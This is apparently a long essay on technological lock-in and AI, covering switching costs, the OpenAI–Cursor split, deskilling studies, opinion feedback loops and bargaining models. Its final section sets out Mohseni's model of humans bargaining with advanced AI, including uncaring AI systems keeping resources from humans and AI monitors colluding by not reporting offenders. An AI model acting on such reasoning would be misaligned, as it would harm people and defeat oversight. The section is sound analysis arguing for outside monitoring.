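If people choose badly because they don't see lock-in coming, telling them about it should help. Saeid Kazemi, Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella, researchers linked to Bocconi University, tested this on managers. According to Bocconi's *Awareness alone is not enough to escape*, the managers imagined that they were Sholes and chose between three keyboards. One rarely jammed but was very slow. Another jammed easily but allowed much faster typing, and could become the best if the technology improved. The third was a compromise between the two.

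One group of managers received no warning. A second group learned that a keyboard is difficult and expensive to change once it is widespread. Two more groups received this warning along with a message about the future, which was pessimistic for one group and optimistic for the other. Most participants chose the option that was safest in the short term. A significant proportion chose the risky keyboard only in the group that received both the warning and the optimistic message.

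The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A warning that mistakes are hard to undo can make people more cautious, which here meant choosing the slow keyboard.

A simpler explanation is that the optimistic message gave managers good reasons to believe that the jamming problem would be solved, which made the fast keyboard a better bet. Managers without that information may have been right to avoid it. In the design Bocconi describes, everyone who received the optimistic message also received the warning, so the optimistic message alone may have changed their choices. Bocconi's account also gives no sample size or percentages. The experiment is modest evidence that a general warning about lock-in does little to change people's choices, and weaker evidence that their choices were mistakes.

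### What ties a customer to an AI model

The increasing returns Arthur describes come from other people's adoptions, whereas switching costs come from a customer's own past use. A hospital can therefore depend heavily on a model that no other hospital uses. But new customers can still choose another supplier, so switching costs alone don't lead to one supplier taking the whole market.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace the model behind its note-drafting software. Its engineers have to reconnect the new model to the patient records and check that it works. Past corrections and examples may be stored in a form that only the old supplier's system can use. Doctors have learned how to phrase requests to the old model and which of its mistakes to look out for. The hospital may also have built other tools around it, with instructions and tests that suit its particular habits. *Solipsistic Superintelligence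 is Unlikely to be Cooperative* similarly names infrastructure dependencies and behavioural habits, along with network effects, as possible sources of lock-in after AI deployment. (If staff have lost the skill to work without AI, the hospital may find it cheap to change supplier and still very expensive to give up AI.)

Switching costs less when two suppliers accept requests in the same format, because engineers can redirect the software with little rewriting. They still have to test it, and the doctors still have to adjust. A customer who has to leave also loses less if the next-best model is nearly as good.

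A hospital that stays with a worse model isn't necessarily trapped. Suppose a rival's model would be worth 2 more per month, and switching costs 10. Switching is worthwhile only if the rival stays ahead for more than five months. If the current supplier usually catches up within three, the hospital does better to wait. If a common interface cut the cost of switching to 1, the same three-month lead would be worth 6, and the hospital should switch.

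A customer can weigh the cost of switching against the value of the alternatives only when leaving is its own choice. If the supplier ends the contract, the customer bears that cost whatever the alternatives are worth.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 this happened to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from different companies. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, for $60 billion, and the deal closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models.

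OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes 12 November as the shutoff date, giving 76 days' notice, which it describes as the longest the contract provides. OpenAI's stated reason was that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Shah and Kalia of Reuters report that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Anysphere's sale therefore gave OpenAI, its supplier, a way to end the contract that it had not had before.

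Cursor already had a substitute for OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had jointly released Grok 4.5 in July, and that it was already available on every Cursor plan. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models can also keep using supported ones in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor's larger loss may be its contractual access to OpenAI's future models, starting with Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

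So a large customer and its supplier can separate within a few months, at least in theory. In early October 2026 the shutoff had not yet happened, and it was too soon to know how many programmers would leave Cursor or find the alternatives worse. Cursor is also an unusually easy case, because its product already offered a choice of models. A hospital that had built its triage around a single model could struggle to switch in 76 days.

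The split may also make it harder for programmers to change models later. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC expects the withdrawal to push the market towards tighter integration between models and the tools that run them. Changing models might then require changing tools as well.

### When the trap is too little adoption

Lock-in can also keep people from using a technology enough. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI system, use it for the tasks where it saves them time, or reorganise their work around it. Its running example is software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor who uses it only for notes gets home earlier, but waiting lists get shorter only if enough doctors change their appointment patterns for the booking system and support staff to change too.

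Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor who uses the software only for notes gets a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. Reorganising has a direct benefit of 2 and a cost of 4, because the rest of the clinic still runs on the old timetable, so a doctor who reorganises alone loses 2. If nearly everyone reorganises, each doctor also receives a share of the wider gains worth 8, for a net gain of 6.

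Both patterns are stable. If everyone uses the software only for notes, no doctor wants to be the first to reorganise, and if everyone has reorganised, nobody wants to go back. The tipping point between them is where a doctor's share of the wider gains reaches 4, just enough to cover the difference between a loss of 2 and a gain of 2. Suppose the share reaches 4 when effective adoption is 60%, and a doctor who uses the software only for notes counts as a fifth of one who reorganises. If no doctor rejects the software, the tipping point comes when half the doctors have reorganised, since they contribute 50% and the other half contribute 10%. A clinic that starts with 40% of its doctors reorganising goes back to using the software only for notes, while one that starts with 60% ends up with every doctor reorganising.

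Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the hospital doesn't fix this, since it employs all the doctors and would gain from the change, like the large firm that could have retrained its typists. Ercole's answer is that the doctors may not believe they will get their share of the gains. Once they have reorganised, the hospital can keep the gains or fill the saved time with more patients, and the temptation to do so grows with the size of the gains. This is a commitment problem, and Ercole's most robust remedy is a contract that sets the doctors' share in advance.

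In the model, a failed attempt to reorganise can make the next one easier. While adoption is above the threshold, reorganising gets easier as people forget the old routines, and it doesn't get harder again if the attempt collapses. Broken promises can offset this gain by making the doctors less willing to try again. However, Ercole has not fitted the model to data, and a real clinic that returned to its old timetable might well relearn its old routines and lose this advantage.

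Calling this a "trap" also assumes that full adoption is best for everyone. For the earlier hospital and its supplier, the best plan was to stop at notes and keep a fallback. In Ercole's model, stopping at notes is a mistake because the next step leads to higher payoffs. A survey of adoption rates couldn't distinguish the two hospitals, because every doctor at both uses the software.

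## How reliance changes skills and beliefs

Switching costs come from what a customer has built around a system. Relying on AI for years also changes a hospital's doctors, who get less practice at some tasks and may come to hold different views. Either change can make it harder to go back to working without AI, even if the hospital can cancel every contract immediately.

### A model of skill and delegation

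In Huang and Vishnoi's model, AI help raises performance at first and lowers it later. One person faces many similar tasks. At any moment, the person has a skill, s, between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect work, and delegates a share, p, of the tasks to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill, a. The loss on a task measures how far the work falls short of perfect, and equals (1 − s)² if the person does it and (1 − a)² if the AI does.

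Skill changes like this:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

Inside the square brackets, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from practice, which is larger when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The term Δps represents forgetting, which is larger when the person delegates more and has more skill to lose. The decay rate, Δ, sets how quickly skill fades with disuse, and the factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

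Delegation changes like this:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The term in square brackets compares the person's loss with the AI's. Delegation grows while the AI does better work than the person and shrinks once the person does better. The parameter κ sets how quickly the person adjusts. The person is a myopic chooser who responds to the quality of today's work without considering how delegating will affect their skill.

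Suppose the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the decay rate is 2. A person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 when working alone, while the AI's loss is 0.25. If the person delegates 30% of tasks, their average loss falls to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.327, so the first step benefits them. The table shows what the equations imply after that if κ is 3. Time is in arbitrary units, and figures are rounded.

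| Time | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Loss with AI | Skill without AI | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Eventually | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

By time 0.3, the person would be doing better work if they had never used the AI. They are unlikely to notice, because their skill and their work are both still improving. Their skill peaks at about time 0.43, when they delegate about 40% of tasks. From then on, forgetting outweighs practice, the AI's lead grows, and the person delegates more. The work gets slightly worse for a while, though never as bad as it was at the start, and eventually settles at the AI's level. A manager who checked only the finished work would see a modest but lasting improvement.

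### Why better AI can leave people less skilled

In this model, nearly every path leads either to a fully skilled person who delegates nothing or to a person with no skill left who delegates everything. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It passes through a balance point where the person is as good as the AI and practice offsets forgetting. Setting both square brackets to zero gives s = a and p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa) at this point. For example, if the AI's skill a is 0.5 and the decay rate Δ is 2, the person's skill s is 0.5 and the delegated share p is one third.

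The more skilled people are, the more they can delegate to AI and still recover their skills. A beginner can end up in the low-skill state after delegating only a little, and anyone with less than perfect skill will end up there if they start with heavy enough reliance.

If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of one ninth. Someone with a skill of 0.6 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks does better work than the weaker AI, so if they use that AI, they delegate less over time and end up fully skilled. If they use the stronger AI, which does better work than they do, they delegate more and end up with no skill. A better AI does the delegated tasks better, but there are also more starting points from which people lose their skill.

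The two end states arise only because people adjust their reliance to results. Someone who always delegated exactly 30% of tasks would reach a skill of about 0.54, slightly above the weaker AI's, from any starting point. A fixed quota would therefore keep the person in the table out of the worse end state, but they would have to stick to it while the AI was still doing better work, which is harder if rivals are delegating everything.

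Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI, and uses it, will eventually do worse work than if they had never used it. This result depends on the assumption that people who practise alone keep improving towards perfection. If practice stopped helping at a skill of 0.7, handing everything to an AI with a skill of 0.8 would permanently cut the loss from 0.09 to 0.04. The main version of the model also assumes that people learn nothing from the work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn by studying the AI's answers, the model still has a low-skill state, but people in it have some skill.

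The model is intended to show the general pattern and hasn't been calibrated to human behaviour. Nobody has shown that the decay rate for reading scans or writing code is 2, or that any real person is near the dividing curve.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

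Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study period, in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to this heavier workload as a possible cause of the fall in detection. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest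 falls, as they would if their early figures had been unusually good by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found one or more polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

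| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 1.03 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times as high as before (0.76 to 1.12). Both figures are adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. That is below both intervals, but the two studies counted different growths.

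The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. They also gained up to two years of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. The fall among the Polish doctors might therefore disappear once they stop using AI completely. If so, they may have become less attentive without becoming less able. This would be much less serious than the loss in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where people have to rebuild their skill through practice. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so under the model they have no reason to rely on it more.

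### Learning with an assistant

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the kinds of skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required learning Trio, an unfamiliar tool for writing programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

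The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (That is about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin report 17%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had the AI write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes, and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, took 24 minutes, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been keener to learn.

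Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger randomised experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers, then did three more with no help. The AI group solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the group without AI. But the study had dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid being dropped by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened people before giving anyone help, and the gap among the remaining 585 participants shrank to 71% against 77%. This estimate is more believable, and the effect is small, at 0.2 standard deviations.

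Most people with AI in the second experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The two kinds of user had similar scores beforehand, but they weren't randomly assigned to use the AI in these ways. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. The assistant was also removed without warning, so some of the gap could reflect annoyance or surprise.

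Assistance doesn't always harm learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who practised with an early code generator got 1.8 times as much of their code right during training as those who practised without it. They then did about as well as the other group on a test without the generator. A week later they did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. While practising, they had shown that they understood the generated code, which may be why they didn't fall behind.

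Differences in skill can be hard to see in finished work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people's results on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

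*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Most users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of elite programming competitions. This looks a little like the model, in which highly skilled people can use some AI without their skills declining. But the difference could also arise because elite competitions admit only people who have used AI in ways that helped them learn.

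These experiments moderately support the part of the model in which delegating a task slows learning. None shows that people delegate more as their skill falls, the part that produces two end states. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), datasets of real AI use contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. Huang and Vishnoi suggest giving people occasional tasks without AI over a long period, estimating the dividing curve from the results, and checking whether people on opposite sides of it move apart.

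### Does lost skill matter if the AI stays?

Few people mind that they can't do long division quickly, because they expect to have a calculator. If AI remains available, a hospital could reasonably care only about how well doctors perform with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If that gain lasts, the service may still be better even if radiologists become a little worse at working alone. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so keeping the doctor in charge lowered the score, at least on those cases.

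The Polish results are less encouraging. In the months after the AI arrived, examinations with the tool switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than the 22.4% found without it in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% doctors had found before they had AI. Someone comparing examinations with and without AI in only those later months would have concluded that the tool raised detection by about 3 percentage points. If the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% without AI was a real loss of skill, the tool only partly made up for it. However, the heavier workload could also explain both lower figures, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

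People also need skill to notice when the AI is wrong. In the studies Sánchez reviews, the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and bad advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. Anthropic likewise argues in its summary of the Trio trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. The programmers in that trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill an overseer needs. Sánchez finds evidence that relying on AI impairs performance but cautions that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

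The AI may also become unavailable through an outage, a cyberattack or the end of a contract. Suppose an AI with a skill of 0.8 does all the work, for a loss of 0.04, and the staff have no skill left, so the loss is 1 whenever the AI is down. Staff who had kept a skill of 0.7 and worked without AI would have a loss of 0.09. Relying on the AI is better overall as long as it is down less than about 5% of the time. Most software is down far less than that, so for routine work the objection is often right. The objection is weaker if a single failure could kill someone, and it leaves out the leverage a supplier gains over a customer who can't work without its product.

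The case for keeping skills is therefore strongest where errors are serious and hard to spot. A hospital, for example, could measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, and set aside some cases for them to practice on without it.

### When people learn from a model that learns from people

Reliance can also change what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people. Each round could make the opinions seem better supported, even if nobody has found new evidence.

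In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps taking their own measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines the people's beliefs with its own and tells everyone the result. Each person then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what that person told it earlier. So people count their own evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

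The strength of the loop depends on trust. The AI gives weight λ1 to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ2 to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as having a tenth of its stated precision.

Suppose there are 100 people and one AI, so N is 101, and both weights are 0.1. If the AI becomes more confident by 1 unit, each person becomes more confident by 0.1. The AI's confidence then rises by a tenth of each person's increase, which is 0.01 per person. Across 100 people this adds up to 1 unit, the same as the original increase. In general, an initial increase of 1 unit leads to a further increase of (N − 1)λ1λ2, so the threshold is (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1.

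If both weights are 0.09, the AI gets back 0.81 units, and after ten rounds the echo shrinks to about 0.12. If both are 0.11, it gets back 1.21 units, and after ten rounds the echo grows to almost 7. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth, although at the threshold they are overconfident on the way. Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so later evidence counts for less and less. People become very confident in a value determined largely by chance errors in the earliest measurements.

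Qiu and colleagues call that value false, but in the model this means only that it isn't exactly right. The average of 100 independent measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one, so the group could settle quite close to the truth. The loop is more dangerous if people start with the same error, which averaging doesn't remove, or if the truth changes after they stop listening to new evidence.

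An AI with millions of users isn't necessarily far above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI gives all its users' beliefs a combined weight of 1, however many users there are, then (N − 1)λ1 is always 1, and the loop grows only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also counteract the loop.

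### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with views on four topics, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations, taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round the authority read everyone's views and announced a combined view, and the simulated people updated theirs. On every topic, opinion converged near one extreme or the other. Views on the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, began in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

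This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language as well as numbers. It is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and told how much to trust it. The simulated people also had no new facts to consider and no friends to argue with.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

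They then looked at when the site switched to newer versions of a model, which may have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test. On all six measures they tried, variety among the most active 1% of users was also lower after more updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

The turns at the switch dates are the most interesting evidence here, because gradual changes in who uses a chatbot wouldn't normally produce a sudden turn on a particular day. But a new version can change how people write for many reasons other than having learned from its users, such as being better at certain tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not what they think about them, so users could all write about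 abortion and disagree completely, or write about many different subjects and share the same mistaken assumptions.

So the usage data justifies testing the hypothesis, but it is so far only weak evidence that AI is locking people into false beliefs. AI companies could test it by randomly varying what their chatbots show different users and tracking those users' opinions over months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a similar test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

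## Shifts in bargaining power from one agreement to the next

The hospital and its supplier in the earlier example always got equal payoffs, but real suppliers set prices. A supplier that knows a hospital's staff can't work without its software can ask for a higher price at the next renewal, and the hospital may agree because its alternatives have got worse. If the new contract further weakens the staff's skills, the supplier will have even more bargaining power at the following renewal.

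Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in disputes over land, because territory is valuable in itself and also helps a state fight for more. Fearon (1996) models such disputes in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. He suggests that the model might also apply to firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war, or to parties negotiating over an electoral system.

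### Giving up territory in slices

In the model, two states share some territory. In each period, state 1 proposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently, and fighting harms both sides. State 1's chance of winning rises with the amount of territory it held in the previous period, so if state 2 concedes territory in one period, it is less likely to win a war in the next.

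Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole territory yields 1 per period, that each state values each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that a war causes each side a loss of 1. Holding the whole territory forever is then worth 10. Suppose also that each state starts with half the territory and that its chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory.

If state 2 fights at the start, it has an even chance of getting 10 and loses 1 to the war, so fighting is worth 4. If it instead gives up 1% of the territory, it gets 0.49 now and can still fight in the next period, when fighting will be worth 3.9. The total is 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9, which is also 4. So state 2 gains nothing by fighting, and if state 1 asks for slightly less than 1%, accepting is better than fighting.

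In the next period, state 2's payoff from refusing is 3.9 instead of 4, and it gives up another 1% of the territory. After 40 periods it has a tenth of the territory left. The cost of war then equals what state 2 could expect to gain by fighting, so state 1 can take the rest.

When the chance of winning equals the share of territory and state 2 is indifferent to risk, each slice has size c(1 − δ)², where c is state 2's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. Here c is 1 and δ is 0.9, so each slice is 1% of the territory. State 2 loses territory faster if its cost of war is higher, and more slowly if it gives more weight to the future.

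State 2 resists more than it would if land had no effect on power. If its chance of winning were fixed at one half, state 1 could demand an extra 10% immediately, and the division would then stay at 60–40. Measured from the start, state 2's total payoff is 4 whether it slowly loses everything or loses a tenth of the territory at once. The payoffs are equal because state 2 gives little weight to the distant periods in which it has nothing, though its citizens in period 41 would probably prefer the single early loss.

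### When the losses stop

State 2 doesn't always lose everything. The outcome depends on how strongly a state's territory affects its chance of winning, as the table shows for the same invented numbers.

| Increase in the chance of winning from an extra 10% of the territory | Outcome from equal starting shares |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | State 1's share rises towards 70% and stays there |
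| 10 percentage points | State 1 has everything after 41 periods |
| 20 percentage points | State 1 has everything after 23 periods |

In the first row, state 2 still has a 40% chance of winning when it holds only 30% of the territory. Fighting would then be worth 3, the same as keeping 30% forever, so it would go to war over any further demand. In the last row, state 2's chance of winning has dropped to 30% by the time it holds 40% of the territory, and each loss makes the next demand harder to resist.

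State 1 does well in all three rows partly because it makes the proposals. But in the last row, if it started with less than 40% of the territory, it would have to make the concessions itself and would end up with only 10%. As with Arthur's increasing returns, a modest early lead can decide who wins. Fearon shows that similar results hold for many ways of bargaining, as long as either side can fight in any period and territory keeps moving in the same direction. If power depends only weakly on territory, the states settle near an even division unless their initial shares are very unequal. If it depends strongly on territory, a state that starts with a clear lead eliminates the other or nearly does.

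Whether a supplier's demands on a hospital level off depends on how much each contract reduces the hospital's ability to refuse the next one. A hospital that hands over note-taking but could still leave at moderate cost should expect the demands to level off. They may never do so if each renewal removes a large part of what the hospital would need to leave.

Neither side fights in these examples, because state 1 can always make its demand small enough for state 2 to accept. War becomes possible when even a small concession would greatly change the balance of power. Suppose that the states hold equal territory, that state 1 has a 70% chance of winning, and that control of a mountain pass on the border would raise its chance to 95%. War is worth 6 to state 1 and 2 to state 2, so state 1 prefers it to the current division, which gives each state 5. A permanent 65–35 split would give them 6.5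 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. But it would also give state 1 the pass, and state 1 could then take everything, because state 2 would no longer gain from fighting. So state 2 refuses, and they fight. This is the commitment problem that kept the elite from reforming the monarchy in the earlier example.

However, rising demands don't prove that power has shifted. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023), a preliminary draft, models a proposer, such as a supplier setting a price, who doesn't know how much the other side will tolerate. Jean Tirole had shown that if the customer's tolerance is fixed, the supplier should choose one price and keep it. Gieczewski adds small random changes in the customer's circumstances that the supplier can't see. A slight price rise then loses the customer only if the customer is already near its limit and having a bad month. This risk is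 so small that the supplier keeps raising the price until the customer leaves, at least if the customer is the less patient of the two. The customer's alternatives never get worse in this model, and it can leave at any time. A hospital whose supplier keeps raising prices would therefore need to check whether its own alternatives have deteriorated to know whether it has lost bargaining power.

### Humans bargaining with AI

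In Mohseni's bargaining model, humanity and advanced AI divide one unit of resources. Mohseni assumes that AI systems act as if they have goals, but makes no claim about their inner states.

If humans get a share x of resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of 0.632. If AI raises s to 4, humans need a share of only 1/s, or 0.25, to be as well off as before.

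The AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get the minimum share they need to keep their work and institutions going. Suppose this minimum is only 0.05. If humans get less, the AI's output falls to θκ(1 − x), where θ is its independence from humans, ranging from 0, when it can produce nothing without them, to 1, when it doesn't need them at all.

An AI that doesn't care about people compares what it would produce under a deal, κ(1 − x), with what it could produce using all the resources by itself, κθ. It would therefore concede a share of at most 1 − θ. Capability, κ, cancels out of the comparison, so a more powerful AI that depends on people to the same degree would concede just as much.

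Suppose refusing a deal would leave humans with half their baseline, or 0.316. The last column of the table shows the standard Nash bargaining solution for equal bargaining power, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over refusing.

| Independence (θ) | Most the AI would concede | Human payoff from that share | Human payoff with equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.959 | 0.76 |
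| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.551 | 0.44 |

At an independence of 0.8, the best available deal gives humans 0.551, which is below their baseline of 0.632. They still accept it, because they would get only 0.316 without a deal. With these numbers, no deal can both satisfy the AI and restore the human baseline once independence reaches 0.75.

The parties may not reach a favourable deal even when one is possible. Humans would accept any share above about 0.095, so an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could hold them close to 0.316 in every row, even when it depended on them heavily. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings. At 62% of them, some deal would have left both humans and an uncaring AI better off than they would be without each other, but they reached such a deal at only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of settings tested, so they are not estimates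 of how likely each outcome is.

The limit depends on how independent AI is of people, so Mohseni recommends monitoring both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still comes from people.

Humans also have leverage if they can harm the AI when it refuses them. If they could destroy 10% of its potential output when talks failed, an AI with an independence of 0.8 would concede up to 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the best human payoff would rise to 0.70. But if the AI's capability then grew tenfold and the damage humans could do stayed the same, that damage would be only 1% of its output, and the best human payoff would fall to 0.57, below the baseline again. Mohseni recommends preserving humans' ability to do such damage, since it is the only leverage they have left once the AI doesn't need them.

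An AI might also leave humans more because it cares about them. In the model, the AI gives the human payoff a weight of α and its own output a weight of 1 − α. When the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, humans with a productivity of 4 do better than their baseline only if α is above about 0.87 for an AI capability of 10, or above about 0.99 for a capability of 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures each side's payoff. Mohseni argues more generally that the required weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

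Competition between AI systems could make it harder to keep that weight high. Suppose caring systems leave humans a quarter of the resources, uncaring ones keep everything, and systems spread faster when they keep more. If monitors catch an uncaring system half the time and take 40% of its resources, its expected loss is 20%, less than the 25% a caring system gives away, so uncaring systems spread. If monitors catch it 75% of the time, its expected loss is 30% and uncaring systems die out.

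However, if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems and only caring ones report offenders, uncaring systems will still take over once they hold more than a sixth of the resources. Mohseni therefore recommends using outside monitors and making the expected penalty at least as large as the share that caring systems leave to humans. Penalties include developers retiring a system and customers abandoning it.

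### Halting a transition that could help both sides

If people foresee a worse deal later, they may try to stop the transition while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period version, humans and the AI make an agreement, and then humans decide whether to allow a more capable and independent AI. If humans refuse, the first agreement continues.

Suppose the first agreement is the one in the first row of the table with equal bargaining power. Humans get 0.76, and the AI, with a capability of 1, gets 0.65. In the second period, capability and human productivity would both rise to 10, and independence would rise to 0.9. The AI would then concede at most 0.1, which would give humans 0.63, less than the 0.76 they would keep by halting.

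Yet if the AI gave humans a share of 0.2 in the second period, humans would get 0.86 and the AI would get 8. Both would gain a great deal compared with halting. But by then the AI could produce 9 without humans, so it would have no reason to honour a promise of 0.2. If it could bind itself beforehand, humans would let the transition go ahead.

In Mohseni's worked example, if the AI gives no weight to humans' payoff, humans halt the transition in 65% of the second-period conditions tested, even though continuing could have benefited both sides. The figure rises to 86% at a weight of 0.8, because the AI then gives humans a better first agreement, which leaves them with more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear only when the weight exceeds about 0.995.

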